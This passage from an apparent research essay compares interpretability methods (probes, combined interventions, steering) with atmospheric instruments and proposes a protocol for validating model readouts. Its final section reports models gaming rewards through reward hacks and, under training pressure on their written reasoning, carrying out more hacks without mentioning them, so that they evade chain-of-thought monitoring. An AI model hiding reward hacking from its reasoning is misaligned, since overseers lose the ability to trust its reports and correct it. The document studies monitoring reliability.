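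Another Llama experiment illustrates the middle two. Swapping harmful content for harmless content moved the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the swap worked. The swap's effect on the model's tendency to refuse varied in sign from one request to the next, because Llama already refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests, which left little room for movement. The refusal results alone would have suggested a broken method. A calculation from saved results gave an error range of −2.3 to 4.9 for a ratio that should normally lie between 0 and 1, and showed that no feasible sample size would narrow it enough.

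A comparison with random directions also overturned one of the program's own results. Pushing Llama's activations along a direction for harmfulness had appeared to flip 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. In a later test that used pushes of equal length, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some random directions flipped well over half of the replies that had been close to the borderline. The number of flipped replies was therefore not evidence about harmfulness in particular.

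The evidence for the rules is narrow. It covers four models from one research program, and the paper demonstrates each failure on only one or two of them. It includes only failures that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the rules miss. The paper also reports an error in an earlier published paper, which had said that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. After a correction for the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about 2. The error was found in a fresh reading after publication, and the paper doesn't claim that the rules would have caught it.

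A warning based on the participation ratio can also be wrong. The ratio was low at gpt-oss-20b's decision token, but the positive control still scored 0.53, above the null's 0.48. The control is the better test, and the ratio is mainly useful for deciding where to run it.

### Working back from combined interventions

A hospital CT scanner sends X-rays through the body at many angles, then calculates what lies inside from the combined measurements. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes experiments on neural networks in the same terms. Researchers change several parts of a network at once, record how the output changes and work back to the effect of each part. The equation,

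y = Ax + w,

has the same form as the one for atmospheric instruments. Here x lists the unknown effects, and each row of A records how much one experiment changed each part. The measured changes in output are y, and w is whatever the simple sum misses.

Suppose raising two parts by one unit each increases the output by 5, and raising the first while lowering the second increases it by 1. Their effects per unit must then be 3 and 2. If raising both by two units increases the output by 8 instead of the expected 10, the difference, w, is −2, and the effects no longer add up at that size.

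Combining interventions can reduce the number of experiments needed. In a small transformer with 32 places to intervene, 12 combined interventions were enough to predict the results of new combinations with an R² of 0.935, while testing each place separately would have taken 32. The saving depended on the prior assumption that only a few effects are large. That assumption held here, as four of the 32 places accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect.

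The size of an intervention involves a trade-off. A network's response curves, so a large change departs further from the straight line that the equation assumes. With a small change, the response is also small, and dividing it by the size of the change magnifies any error in measuring it. If ε is the size, Erramilli's limit on the error has the form

error ≤ cε + τ/ε + ν,

where c reflects the curvature, τ is the error in the response before the division, and ν is sampling error that remains afterwards. With c = 1, τ = 0.01 and ν = 0, the limit is 1.01 for a change of size 1 and also 1.01 for a change of size 0.01. At the best size, √(τ/c) = 0.1, it is only 0.2. Erramilli did not estimate c and τ for a real network, so the formula explains the trade-off without yet telling anyone which size to use.

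Using the gradient takes less compute, because it gives the effects of tiny changes to every part in a single backward pass through the network. It may not predict the effects of larger changes. In the small transformer, the response flattened out as interventions grew, so the gradient predicted effects that were too large. At a size of 8, its R² on new interventions was 0.818. Multiplying every prediction by the same fitted number, or *gain*, raised this to 0.960, close to the 0.969 achieved by estimating the effects from scratch. Fitting the gain on just eight test interventions gave 0.948. At a size of 5, the gain only raised R² from 0.943 to 0.963.

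The gain serves the same purpose as the slope that engineers fitted for each sodar at Høvsøre. Just as one slope could not correct the Scintec, one gain is not enough when parts of a network depend on one another. Erramilli gives an example from GPT-2, which had to choose between two names. Removing the main attention heads that favour the right name cut that name's lead by 0.463, and removing their backups cut it by 0.350. Removing both cut it by 1.869, although the separate cuts add up to only 0.813. Multiplying by 2.3 would correct the prediction for removing both, but it would make the predictions for removing each group alone wrong.

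Erramilli's remedy is to test the simple equation on new interventions and add terms only if it fails. For GPT-2, adding one term for the interaction between the main heads and some others that suppress copied names raised R² from 0.752 to 0.887. For refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated sum of separate effects already reached an R² of 0.983, and adding interactions did not detectably improve it.

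### A protocol for reading a model

The protocol below adapts five habits of people who work with sodars, ceilometers and radiosondes. No source sets it out. The last column shows how far evidence from AI supports each habit.

| Habit | What it would mean for a model | Support in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | List the layers, tokens, text lengths and kinds of text on which the tool has passed a test | Good evidence |
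| "No reading" | Withhold the result where a positive control scores no better than the null | Evidence from one program; routine use is a proposal |
| Stated uncertainty | Include errors from labels, wording and choice of layer, as well as from sampling | Evidence that these errors matter; a full error range is a proposal |
| A second instrument | Use one with different faults | A few successful cases; routine use is a proposal |
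| Rechecking | Repeat the tests on known cases whenever the model changes | Mostly a proposal |

Google DeepMind's monitoring probes provide the clearest case for stating an operating range, because one of them worked on short prompts and failed on long ones. Reblitz-Richardson's results show that the range should also specify the layer and token. The tests on medical questions showed that unfamiliar wording is a poor guide to where a tool will fail, so the range has to be determined by testing the tool.

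A tool should report "no reading" separately from a score near the threshold. The Google DeepMind team successfully passed uncertain requests to a larger model, which is good evidence for letting a probe defer. But a probe that has learned the wrong thing can be wrong with high confidence, and only a control would reveal that. Users also need to know how many readings are missing. If a tool can read 600 of 1,000 transcripts and flags 6, it has flagged 1% of those it could read and provided no information about the other 400, which may well be the unusual ones.

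A good first step in reporting uncertainty would be to state how large an effect the test could have missed. If a tool flags none of 50 randomly chosen transcripts, it could still flag about 6% of the full set. That figure covers only sampling error. Other errors can be much larger, as suggested by Noël's experiments on evaluation awareness, where a change of wording reversed the apparent effect of model size.

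A second tool helps only if it fails on different cases. If two detectors each miss 10% of lies, only 1% will escape both when their misses are independent, but 10% will when they miss the same lies. Two probes trained on the same labels will share any mistakes in those labels, much as neighbouring ceilometers shared an assumed lidar ratio. Anthropic's search for the cause of Claude's Russian replies is a better example of a second check, because researchers confirmed the verbalizer's suggestion in the training data. With planted states, researchers could count how often two tools miss the same case before relying on both.

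The argument for rechecking comes partly from sodars, which need recalibrating at least once a season. In AI, the calculation that was correct for Llama was three times too high for OLMo, so a method that works on one kind of model can fail on another. Switching to a different kind of model is a larger change than most updates, so this result doesn't show how quickly an ordinary update would make a probe unreliable. Repeating the tests after every round of training is therefore a cautious guess about how often they're needed.

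### Experiments nobody can do on the weather

In some ways, language models are much easier to study than the atmosphere. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model exactly, which they can't do with the wind, so two tools can read the same state with no co-location error. Researchers can also change one part, run the model again and subtract one result from the other, which cancels out everything the runs have in common.

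These experiments disturb what they measure. A radiosonde hardly affects the wind, but each row of Erramilli's matrix A is also a change to the network, so the choice of measurement affects the error w. One of Erramilli's tests used a transformer compiled from a program that detects the letter A followed by B. The network had one number for "true" and another for "false". Setting both to zero, which never happens in normal use, made the network's output fit worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.51. Part of that damage came from the abnormal combination itself, so the result overstates how much the network depends on the detector.

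Successful control doesn't prove that a reading is correct either. Erramilli trained the small transformer on sequences produced by two independent random processes, then tried to steer its representation of one of them. A deliberately bad estimate that mixed in half of the other process, used with an equally mixed steering direction, still cut the error from 25.02 to 4.81. But it also roughly doubled the movement in the model's representation of the other process, from 0.037 to 0.079, which a check of the target alone would have missed.

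### What takes the place of the Doppler formula?

A sodar's formula comes from physics and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. An engineer can describe the wind by its eastward and northward components or by its speed and direction, and convert exactly between the two.

In a neural network, whether a simple formula works can depend on the choice of coordinates. When Erramilli described the compiled program with a coordinate for "A followed by B", a sum of separate effects predicted the detector perfectly. When he described the same program with only the coordinates for the previous letter and the current one, a sum explained about half of the variance, and restoring a perfect fit required a product of the two. Researchers can look up the coordinates for a compiled program, but they have to propose them for a trained language model. The measured effects are also averages over particular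 prompts and may describe none of those prompts well if the model handles them in different ways.

Definitions are a problem in both fields, but a bigger one for AI models. Meteorologists have no exact definition of a cloud base, but with a full profile of the droplets they can work out where each proposed definition would put it. Researchers have no agreed equivalent of that profile for a model's beliefs, so they can't compare definitions of belief in the same way.

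Even a value that can be calculated exactly may not be the right standard for checking a probe. In Erramilli's small transformer, one can calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe about the random process after each token. A linear probe matched these values with an R² of about 0.99, yet steering with the probe sometimes worked slightly better than steering with the exact values. Erramilli's explanation is that the probe can be closer to what the model represents. If so, scoring the probe against the ideal beliefs would count some correct readings as errors, as scoring against truth labels does when a model is mistaken.

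### Training that changes the reading

The comparison is weakest where training affects the signal. A weak echo may cause a sodar to give a wrong reading, but nothing adjusts the air to make the echo look better. Developers do adjust models to improve their scores, and this can change a readout without improving the behavior it is supposed to track.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google's penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the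 solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who had used the written reasoning as a gauge would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46.

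In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The training run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that such training may hide misconduct or make deliberate misconduct look unintentional, but adds that Anthropic does not currently rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report. The fault could also spread if developers use text from an affected model to start training a new one.

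A probe reads activations rather than written reasoning, but training could distort its readings in a similar way if its score influenced the training. Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions, where signs of hacking remained visible after the model had stopped mentioning it. A second instrument for a language model should therefore have different faults from the first, and its readings should play no part in the model's training. Researchers should also repeat the comparison after training, since agreement beforehand would not have revealed this failure.
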